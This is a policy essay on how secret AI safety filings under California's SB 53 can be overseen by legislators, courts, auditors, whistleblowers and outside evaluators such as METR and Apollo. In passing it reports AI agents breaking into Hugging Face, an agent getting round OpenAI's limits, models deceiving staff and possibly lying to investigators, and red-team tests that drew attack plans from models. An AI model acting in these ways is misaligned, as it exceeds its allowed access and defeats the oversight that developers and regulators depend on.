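Staff in AI policy move easily between developers, research institutes and government. For example, Singer and colleagues' November 2026 Carnegie study of how California should carry out SB 53 lists new jobs for six of its 18 writers and advisers in its notes. Michael Chen now works at OES, which receives developers' confidential reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 state report that first set out the law's approach, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who helped draft the White House's 2025 AI plan, is now at OpenAI. Two others moved to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and one to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body.

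These moves raise the concern that the same circle of people could write the rules, read the filings and later work for the companies, when nobody else can see the filings. They prove nothing about anyone's judgement. According to the notes, Cuéllar and Ball completed their work on the study before they moved, and the study recommends more reporting of serious incidents to government, which does little to favour developers. Knowing how labs work also makes someone more useful at OES.

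Secrecy also makes officials more valuable to hire, because an official who has read every developer's confidential filings brings a new employer knowledge of its rivals' weaknesses as well as expertise. Trade secret law forbids using some of that knowledge, but a breach would be hard to detect. A waiting period before such officials can join a developer would help, but it would also make jobs at a small agency harder to fill.

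OpenAI's change of position on California's law can be read in several ways. In 2025 the company asked the state to accept federal or European arrangements in place of its own rules. In 2026, according to Engadget, it called SB 53 an "important foundation" and asked California to require monitoring of models in training and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Engadget dates OpenAI's earlier opposition to 2024, but the California bill OpenAI fought that year was SB 1047, and legislators had not yet introduced SB 53.

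The simplest explanation is that OpenAI reconsidered because its own agents had just broken into Hugging Face. The company may also have wanted to help shape rules that were coming anyway. Stigler's work suggests a third possible motive, since established companies can bear costly rules more easily than newcomers can. The rules may still be good. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's point that rules can make drugs or banks safer and still drive out small firms. SB 53 limits this effect by placing most of its duties on large developers.

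When looking for capture, it is more useful to examine the wording of OpenAI's proposal than the company's motives. The monitoring OpenAI asked for would cover break-ins like the Hugging Face attack, but probably not the unfinished visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted, or the agent that got around OpenAI's own limits to reach an outside chatbot. The federal definition of a control incident probably covers all three. If California copied OpenAI's wording, it would catch more incidents than it does today, but it would still be relying on a company's view of which incidents are serious.

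Other evidence points away from capture. California's Attorney General is suing OpenAI, and the Pentagon has blacklisted Anthropic. Neither office seems to favour the industry, but a different one, OES, keeps SB 53's confidential files. OES has said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the law's reporting threshold, a fair reading of a narrow definition and no sign of favouritism. Outsiders cannot know how it has handled the filings it does receive.

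### Public rules and strict supervisors

Defenders of confidential filing can reply that industries capture regulators in public view. One of Stigler's main examples was the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s, which anyone could read. He found that states tended to set lower limits where railways carried freight over shorter distances and so faced stronger competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

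Stigler's evidence didn't fully support his famous sentence. He admitted that a similar test on occupational licensing gave results that were "not robust", and an essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of his article's weaknesses. But the truck limits show that publication isn't enough to prevent capture. In California, too, the industry won a narrower SB 53 in 2025 through changes that a legislative committee publicly listed.

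Publication can even help companies. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) examines how the US Environmental Protection Agency makes rules on pollution and toxic chemicals. Officials must consider everything that anyone submits, so companies have a reason to send enormous amounts of technical material. Groups with less money can't afford to keep reading it and drop out. The agency then hears mainly from the industry, even if its staff are honest and determined. Something similar could happen with AI, where a single risk report can run to 186 pages. Wagner blames the law for not making participants sort and shorten what they send, so she doesn't recommend secrecy. An agency that received reports confidentially would be no better protected, since a company can overwhelm two officials with documents as easily as it can overwhelm the public.

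Bank supervision is the strongest example against the view that secrecy lets companies capture their regulator. American bank examiners work inside banks, read their books and can order changes, and their ratings are secret. The economists Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting. The federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often. Secrecy can't explain the gap, because both kinds of examiner worked in confidence. The researchers found that state examiners were softer partly because they worried about the local economy. California's officials may have similar worries about an industry that employs people and pays taxes in their state.

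Lucca, Seru and Trebbi also traced the careers of bank regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. One would expect the opposite if officials earned those jobs by being lenient. Banks may hire them because they understand strict rules. If AI developers do the same, moves like those in the Carnegie notes are less worrying than they look.

But strict supervision in private can also fail. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had, according to the Federal Reserve's review. The examiners had spotted many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them, and depositors and investors couldn't see the warnings.

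Bank supervisors also have advantages that OES lacks. They can compare thousands of banks, while OES sees reports from a handful of developers, which it can't inspect. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many banks, has to repay insured depositors when a bank fails, so leniency can cost it billions of dollars. OES loses nothing from its own budget if it misjudges a developer.

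## Whether legislatures, courts and inspectors can check the agency

Defenders of confidential filing respond to the fear of a captured or abusive agency by arguing that the agency has overseers too. Legislators set its budget, judges can rule against it, auditors can inspect its files, and insiders can report what it gets wrong. If these people do their jobs, the public may not need to read the filings.

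To do those jobs, an overseer must be able to learn that a filing exists, obtain it, speak about it and act on it. Suppose a developer tells OES that a model has deceived its staff, and OES files the report without acting on it. A state senator who has never heard of the report won't ask for it. If she reads it but can't mention it, she will struggle to persuade her colleagues to act.

| Overseer | Can it learn that a filing exists? | Can it obtain it? | Can it speak about it? | Can it act on it? |
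|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature | Only if OES or someone else tells it | By request or subpoena | Yes; SB 53 sets no limit | Yes, through laws, budgets and hearings |
| California courts | Only if someone sues | Yes; a judge can read it in private | In a ruling, without the secret parts | Only on the dispute before them |
| California State Auditor | Yes, during an audit | Yes | In a public report, without confidential details | It can only recommend |
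| Developers' employees in California | Often, through their work | Sometimes | To certain officials and colleagues | No |
| US Congress | Intelligence agencies must inform its intelligence committees; otherwise it has to ask | By request or subpoena, often after a delay | Not freely, if the filing is classified | Yes, through laws, budgets and hearings |
| Federal courts | Only if someone sues or the government applies for an order | Usually | In a ruling, which may itself be secret | Only on the dispute before them |
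| Federal inspectors general | Yes, within their own agency | Usually, though some department heads can block them on national security grounds | To Congress, and often to the public | They can only recommend |
| Federal officials and developers' employees | Often, through their work | Sometimes | Officials can tell inspectors general and, through set channels, Congress | No |

The federal rows describe general powers, because no federal law yet requires AI developers to file safety reports.

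### California's overseers

SB 53 lets OES send incident reports to the Legislature but doesn't require it to. The annual summary will give legislators anonymous totals, so they may learn that an incident happened without learning where. A committee could then ask OES for the reports and, if it refused, issue a subpoena.

The committee would have trouble discussing the reports, however. California's constitution lets legislators meet in private only for a few purposes, such as personnel decisions, Capitol security and legal advice, and a hearing on an AI incident fits none of them. Members and their staff could read a report privately, but they would have to question OES about it in public, and either keep their questions vague or reveal the details.

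Public hearings can still be useful. At one in August, an OES official said the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold. But legislators knew to ask because the companies had already announced the attack.

Legislators also need a motive to question the agency. The podcast host Rob Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats in each house of California's Legislature. The incoming governor is also a Democrat, so few members with any power would benefit from embarrassing his emergency agency. In Washington, by contrast, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 while a Republican is president, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

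A journalist can sue OES for an incident report, and a judge can read it in private before ruling. The journalist will probably lose once the judge confirms that the document is an incident report, because SB 53 exempts all of them from the public-records act.

Courts would have a larger role if the Legislature adopted the November plan's shutdown power. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. OES would have to investigate after each order and identify lessons. These measures would be a good check on an official who used the power too readily, but would do little about one who used it too rarely, because the company wouldn't complain and nobody else would have seen the evidence. Courts are also reluctant to order officials to use a discretionary power.

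The State Auditor has the strongest formal powers of any overseer. California law gives the auditor access to state agencies' records, including confidential ones, and makes it a crime for officials to refuse. The auditor does examine OES. CBS News' *California audit finds gaps in emergency alerts during Eaton and Palisades fires* reported that the auditor recommended that OES verify through a second source that local agencies had sent their alerts. OES has until June 2027 to carry out the audit's recommendations.

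Public complaints would not prompt a similar audit of AI filings, because nobody outside OES would know that it had ignored a developer's report. Residents knew that the alerts had failed because some of them opened their front doors and saw the fire. Most of the auditor's work begins with a request from legislators, who respond to such complaints. The Legislature could solve this cheaply by ordering an audit of the AI filings every two years, whether or not anyone had complained. The auditor would need AI experts to judge whether OES had understood the reports, but not to check whether it had read them.

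### Employees who know what is missing

Whistleblowers are the only overseers in the table who can check whether a filing is complete. If a company left a failed test out of its quarterly summary, the engineer who ran the test could tell, but an auditor who obtained the summary couldn't.

California law protects every employee who reports a violation of the law to the government, including a violation of SB 53. This protects an engineer who reports that the company hid a critical safety incident or published a false statement about its safety framework. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that employees had no such protection for correcting these statements before SB 53.

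It is harder to report a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 protects employees who report one only if they are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also be specific and substantial, and result from a catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide. An employee who expected an accident to kill 49 people might have no protection, because that toll is below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

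Newsom's expert panel had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The September 2025 amendments instead removed contractors from the bill (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Outside evaluators have no protection either. This is a serious gap because companies often hire contractors to look for weaknesses in their models. When Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for about 50,000 contractors, those contractors were best placed to notice.

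The choice of whom to tell is also narrow. A covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no law is protected only when telling the Attorney General, "a federal authority", a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Telling OES, the Legislature or a newspaper isn't protected. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, so an engineer might be better protected telling the Pentagon than a senator. An employee reporting a violation of the law has more options, including any government agency and any public body holding a hearing.

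If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must meet a demanding standard, proving by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court can also make the company pay her legal fees. The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a negligible amount for a large developer.

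SB 53 also requires large developers to offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates to those who use it, and report the complaints to directors every quarter. It doesn't forbid developers from trying to identify who complained.

A report to the Attorney General is useful only if somebody there understands it. The office announced it was hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. From January 2027 the Attorney General must also publish anonymised information about employees' reports, separately from OES's summary of incidents. If the Attorney General counted five reports of serious incidents from employees in a year when OES counted none from companies, legislators would have good reason to investigate.

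The November plan would extend protection to contractors and former employees, Jefferson Public Radio reports. Covering former employees matters because many people speak up only after they leave. In late November, Newsom asked lawmakers to pass AI safety legislation that his administration had drafted within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Wiblin explains that an ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. The Legislature could make it take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote, or pass it sooner in a special session.

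U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would cover independent contractors as well as employees, and both internal and external reports, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

These rules protect people who report on a developer. An OES employee who saw a colleague hide a filing would rely on a different law, which protects state employees who report misconduct to the State Auditor. SB 53 requires OES to review developers' incident reports, so ignoring one would break the law, but reading it and taking no action probably wouldn't.

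### What the overseers of a secret programme knew

The NSA's bulk collection of telephone records is the best-documented American test of secret oversight. After the September 11 attacks, the NSA began collecting records of Americans' calls, including the numbers, times and lengths but not what people said. From May 2006 the government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The court meets in secret and at the time normally heard only from the government.

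The secret court knew about the programme and renewed its approval about every 90 days, but it relied on the government to describe what the NSA did. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been automatically comparing new records with a list of about 17,800 numbers, only about 1,900 of which met the court's standard of suspicion. The agency had described the list inaccurately for nearly three years. Once the court knew this, Judge Reggie Walton spent several months requiring the NSA to get the court's approval for individual searches. The court didn't write an opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed the collection until August 2013, when the programme was already public.

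The intelligence committees in Congress also knew. The Justice Department wrote a classified explanation for other members before Congress voted to renew Section 215 in 2010, and another in 2011. The House Intelligence Committee held briefings but didn't pass the second explanation on to all members, so many representatives who had joined the House that January voted without seeing it. Members who read either explanation couldn't discuss it with constituents or consult an outside lawyer about it.

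Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, two senators on the intelligence committee, thought the programme was wrong but could only hint at it in public. Wyden warned in 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government interpreted the law. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew the answer was false but didn't say so in public. The Constitution would have protected him from prosecution if he had revealed the programme on the Senate floor, but the Senate could have punished him.

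In June 2013 *The Guardian* published a court order for Verizon's phone records that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body whose members can read classified documents, then studied the NSA's phone records programme. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The programme had helped identify one unknown suspect, who had sent money to a Somali militant group, but the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Three of the five members concluded that Section 215 didn't authorise the programme. The other two thought it was lawful and worth keeping with changes.

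The leak also made it possible to challenge the programme in the ordinary courts. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance programme because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had intercepted their communications. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could use the leaked order to show that the programme covered its own data. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the programme was illegal, and Congress voted to end it the following month.

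Most members of the intelligence committees supported the programme, and several defended it after the leak, so its long survival in secret doesn't prove that its overseers were careless. But for seven years almost nobody who disagreed with them could test their view of the law or of the programme's value. The two senators who disagreed could read about the programme and had votes, but they couldn't tell anyone whose support they needed.

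California's AI filings aren't classified, so a legislator who read one would be much freer to discuss it publicly than Wyden was to discuss the telephone records. Legislators who read reports to the NSA or the Super Intelligence Force may face limits more like his, especially if officials classify the reports.

### The removals of 2025

On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 federal inspectors general by email. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were illegal but declined to reinstate the eight, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

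The Pentagon's inspector general was among those dismissed. That office audits the department where Emil Michael is designing the federal system for AI incident reports. Career staff could keep working, but an inspector general who finds that officials misused a company's report now has reason to expect to be fired for saying so.

Three days after those dismissals, and within a week of taking office, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had evaluated the telephone programme. That left one member, and the board needs three to conduct formal business. Two of the removed members sued, and in May 2025 Walton, the judge who had restricted the NSA in 2009, ruled that the removals were illegal. An appeals court suspended his order that summer, so the board still lacked a quorum.

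Overseers outside the executive branch are harder to remove. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, and the president can't dismiss its head. In spring 2026, at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, GAO staff posed as ordinary users and asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks, without the companies' knowledge. All four models eventually gave largely viable advice. GAO published the findings but withheld the prompts, the instructions for the attacks and which model produced each result, FedScoop reported.

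This lets Congress check what companies and agencies tell it about the risks of products on sale. GAO couldn't have done the same with a model used only inside a company. It would need the agency's file to do that, and intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits.

### Rules that have worked elsewhere

A duty to notify can stop an agency from hiding a document. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained to the inspector general of the intelligence agencies about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The law gave the director of national intelligence seven days to forward an urgent complaint to Congress. When he didn't, the inspector general told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. Congress had the document within about three weeks. The rule worked, but the following April Trump removed the inspector general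 who had applied it.

California could require OES, rather than just allow it, to tell named legislators from both parties about each report within a week. Jefferson Public Radio's list of the November recommendations doesn't include such a duty. Officials could still ignore it, as in 1986, when President Reagan ordered the CIA not to tell Congress about secret arms sales to Iran and Congress learned of them from a Lebanese magazine. But a written deadline makes a failure to notify easy to prove once it is discovered.

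Closed hearings work best when the committee has its own experts. Senate Intelligence Committee staff with security clearances spent years reading more than six million pages about the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, which concluded that the CIA had misled Congress and the White House about how harsh and how useful the interrogations were. The CIA's own inspector general confirmed that CIA employees had searched the committee's computers during the investigation. California's Legislature would need a constitutional amendment to hold closed hearings on AI, but not to hire a few technical staff to read the filings.

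Judges can also read a document in private to check an agency's reasons for secrecy. When they don't, mistakes can last for decades. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued for the accident report. The government said that releasing it would expose secret equipment. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. After the Air Force declassified it in the 1990s, one victim's daughter found that it described poor maintenance but not the secret equipment. In 1974 Congress expressly allowed judges to inspect classified documents in public-records cases, though they still seldom overrule the government on national security. A court could check secrecy claims about AI filings more confidently if it could appoint a technical expert to advise it.

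Dates for automatic release help because they don't depend on someone noticing a problem. American agencies must declassify historically valuable documents after 25 years, with exceptions. That is far too long for AI, where a model may be obsolete within a year. Two years would probably be enough for most incident reports, since by then the company should have fixed the flaw and the details would be of little use to competitors. Legislators would also need to decide who can grant an extension. If the agency can, it will be deciding whether to keep its own records secret. A 1992 law set a 2017 deadline for releasing the records on President Kennedy's assassination but let presidents postpone it, and some records remained secret until 2025.

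The Federal Reserve offers some evidence of how later publication affects candour. Most members of its interest-rate committee learned in 1993 that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings, and it began publishing them five years after each meeting. The economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat also found more conformity among newer members, but found that they prepared more thoroughly, and judged the second effect stronger. Publication may reduce AI developers' candour less, because committee members had been speaking freely in a closed room, whereas a company's lawyers can edit a filing before the agency sees it.

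## Holding the information outside the state

Most of the bodies that oversee an agency are also part of the state, and a president can dismiss some of them. A law could instead place sensitive safety information with a custodian outside both the government and the developer.

A custodian needs the raw information, such as test logs and engineers' own accounts, because relying on a company's summary would leave it as dependent on the company as government officials are. It has to protect the files from thieves and competitors, and warn people who can prevent harm even if the company objects. It also has to give people who will never see the files some reason to believe what it says about them. NASA does most of this for pilots' reports, but it is a government agency. The best private example comes from nuclear power.

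### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to police itself as well as obey stricter federal rules, and that December the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO after the 2010 spill as a possible model for oil companies.

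At that time INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About a third of each 20-person team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and then two weeks on site. INPO then graded the site from 1 (the best) to 5 (problems serious enough to shut it down).

INPO showed its assessments only to the companies' chief executives and site managers. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 companies and read out every site's grade. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it immediately. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was happening at his nuclear plant, and knew less about two of his coal-fired units.

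The grades also affected insurance costs. The industry's mutual insurer could read them at INPO's office, without taking copies, and charged the best plants less. If a company had left INPO, the insurer's board would quickly have discussed ending that company's cover. Federal rules require plant owners to insure against the cost of cleaning up after an accident, so leaving INPO could have put a company's right to operate at risk.

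INPO showed its influence at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but it took a regulator with legal powers to close it. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including staff asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, didn't satisfy the inspectors. In 1987, more than two years after the first report, the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ordered the plant to shut. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several executives lost their jobs.

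### Reports that stayed secret

INPO also compiled reports on safety problems from the candid comments of plant employees. From 1982 it shared them with the NRC, on condition that the NRC didn't pass them on without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act.

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), the D.C. Circuit ended the dispute in INPO's favour by seven votes to four. The court held that commercial information a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company wouldn't customarily release it to the public, even without proof that publication would cause harm.

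The U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) notes that the NRC had the authority to demand such information. If it had, the court would have applied an older test, based mainly on whether publication would cause substantial competitive harm. Accepting the reports as voluntary submissions therefore made them easier to keep secret. The group had warned that agencies and companies could deliberately use voluntary submission to keep information from the public, but the majority saw no reason to interfere with the NRC's choice. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

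The 2019 *Argus Leader* decision made it easier to keep secret even the information that companies must file. An AI custodian that volunteered its reports to a federal agency could expect them to stay confidential. It could warn officials without revealing the information to its members' rivals, but the public would learn no more than it does from a confidential filing.

### What INPO achieved

World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports the results INPO's chief executive claimed in 2010. The typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

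INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and companies earn more when their reactors run without interruption. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticised both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough. It has also asked whether a body the industry pays can be impartial. People living near a plant graded 4 couldn't judge for themselves, because they didn't know its grade.

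Conditions in the industry also helped. In the 1980s most electricity companies had regional monopolies, so they could share what they knew without losing customers, and all expected to suffer if one of them had another accident. The oil spill commission doubted that oil companies would cooperate as easily, since they guard their technology and might fear antitrust claims that they were cooperating illegally with competitors.

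The commission also warned against giving the job to the industry's lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute. Industry representatives had told the commission that the group's safety standards had become so low that almost any company could meet them. Oil companies nevertheless put their new safety centre inside the American Petroleum Institute in 2011.

AI developers are more like the oil companies, because they compete directly and an inspector on loan from one to another would see what the host most wants to hide. But like the nuclear companies, they are few, and a disaster at one could bring harsh rules for all.

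### Developers telling each other

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest AI equivalent of INPO, though it does not carry out inspections. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include SpaceXAI or the Chinese developers.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to warn each other of dangers. Since then, according to the Forum's *Progress Update* (2026), they have exchanged safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance on questions whose answers could help either a scientist or an attacker. The update gives no example of a warning that prevented harm.

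The one specific public account of the agreement in use comes from *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post that relies on Bloomberg. It reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing ways to detect Chinese companies that copy their models by training on the models' answers. This sharing protects the three companies' business at least as much as it protects the public.

The full agreement isn't public, as a commenter notes in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether a member that stays silent faces any consequences. OpenAI and Anthropic are both members, yet Anthropic began searching its test records only after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. There is also no public sign that OpenAI had told other members about its agents' earlier escapes. OpenAI's leaders may not have known enough to warn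 anyone, and a sharing agreement can't fix that.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for clearer legal protection for companies that share safety information. Antitrust law may be one reason. Rivals probably run little legal risk by sharing jailbreaks, but they might break the law by agreeing to delay their next models, even for safety reasons. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts exchanges of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law. A finding that a model can do most AI research isn't a threat indicator, so companies have much less protection when they discuss it.

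Many industries also have an information sharing and analysis centre, usually a non-profit that members fund. Banks opened theirs in 1999. A bank that detects an attack tells the centre, which can warn the others without naming the victim. The government plans a similar centre for AI-enabled attacks, but there is little public information about its progress. That centre could greatly help hospitals, for example, but it would learn little about what happens inside AI companies.

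### Auditors with the state's approval

California has chosen to approve AI auditors without requiring anyone to use them. A law enacted in September, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The governor has ordered agencies to speed up work on both laws.

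SB 813 will help people identify competent custodians for safety information, but it doesn't give approved auditors the right to see any. Developers don't have to hire an auditor, and those that do can pay market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Auditors must report every year on their methods, funding and conflicts of interest, but not on what they found at any company.

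An early version of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to take part, because a company with a certified model would have had a defence against lawsuits over harm. Under the final law, an audit counts only as relevant evidence. That is fairer to victims, but it removes much of a company's incentive to pay for an audit.

The Illinois legislature went further this year, passing a bill that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor annually and give it all the material it reasonably needs (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). The state's Attorney General and emergency agency can read the auditor's report, while the public gets a high-level summary. A federal discussion draft from June would require audits twice a year by licensed auditors with access to unredacted records.

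### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

Anthropic has gone furthest with METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, by 15 October six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its conduct. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted text. These terms are much better than those for METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, which Anthropic could have blocked entirely.

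Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the weapons chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody in their role should have other significant business with the company. Their worry is reasonable, since Accenture could lose far more than an evaluation contract by offending Anthropic.

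OpenAI began with stricter limits on disclosure. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers couldn't independently reveal whether it had.

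On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

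Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is a serious restriction because employees often know what the documents leave out. But Apollo can announce that OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so readers would know where to look. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise because OpenAI grants access according to what each evaluation needs.

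In an emergency, publishing a report may be too slow. An evaluator who found that a model was about to cause serious harm would need to tell the authorities at once, but SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover outside evaluators.

### Who pays and who chooses

| Custodian | Who pays | What it sees | What it can publish | Antitrust risk | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO, as of 2010 | Member companies | Nearly everything about a plant's operation | Its general lessons went to members, without the plant's name | Low, as members rarely competed | None of its own, but the insurer and regulator backed it |
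| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | What members volunteer | General guidance | Higher, as rivals deal directly with each other | None |
| Industry sharing centres | Usually members | What members volunteer | Warnings, mostly to members | Low for cyber threats | None |
| Approved auditors under SB 813 | Usually the audited company | What the company agrees to show | What the company agrees to | Low | None |
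| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic pays Accenture; some non-profits may use their own money | From one topic to most of what risk staff see | Findings, with redactions; some need approval | Low, unless they carry secrets between companies | None |

The AI custodians in the table depend on companies choosing to work with them. This creates the "soft pressure" to stay on good terms that METR's Rif Saurous described to California's senators. An evaluator can give in to it without lying, by choosing a gentler adjective or dropping a question that the company dislikes.

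California's November report recommends licensing auditors and revoking the licences of those that lose their independence. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the report also recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution, provides good evidence for this idea. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 factories. For about half of them, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of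 random assignment. Rechecking a pollution reading is also easier than rechecking a judgement about whether an AI model might deceive its makers.

Letting the state assign auditors would also give it back some power, since a hostile official could send a severe auditor to one company and a lenient one to its rival. Drawing names at random from the licensed list would prevent that, once there are enough qualified auditors to choose from.

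Auditors also need money for computing. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators used one of those models to read the agents' messages, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them, because a version of it had taken part in the attack. INPO, which had a budget of $99 million in 2010, charged each company according to its number of reactors. A similar levy on AI developers would let auditors buy their own computing and choose another company's model to read the messages. One developer, Anthropic, has suggested pooled or government funding.

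European law lets outsiders prompt the state to use its powers. Since June 2026 the EU has had a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can formally alert the Commission to a risk from a model, which allows the Commission to investigate, and a third of the panel's members can ask the Commission to demand documents. American evaluators whose requests are refused can only publicise the refusal.

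### Dividing the files

Several custodians can share responsibility for the information. In the nuclear industry, chief executives knew every site's grade, the insurer could read the grades but not keep them, and the NRC learned of trends and serious problems. Illinois would similarly divide information among auditors, officials and the public. Alternatively, several bodies could each hold a complete copy.

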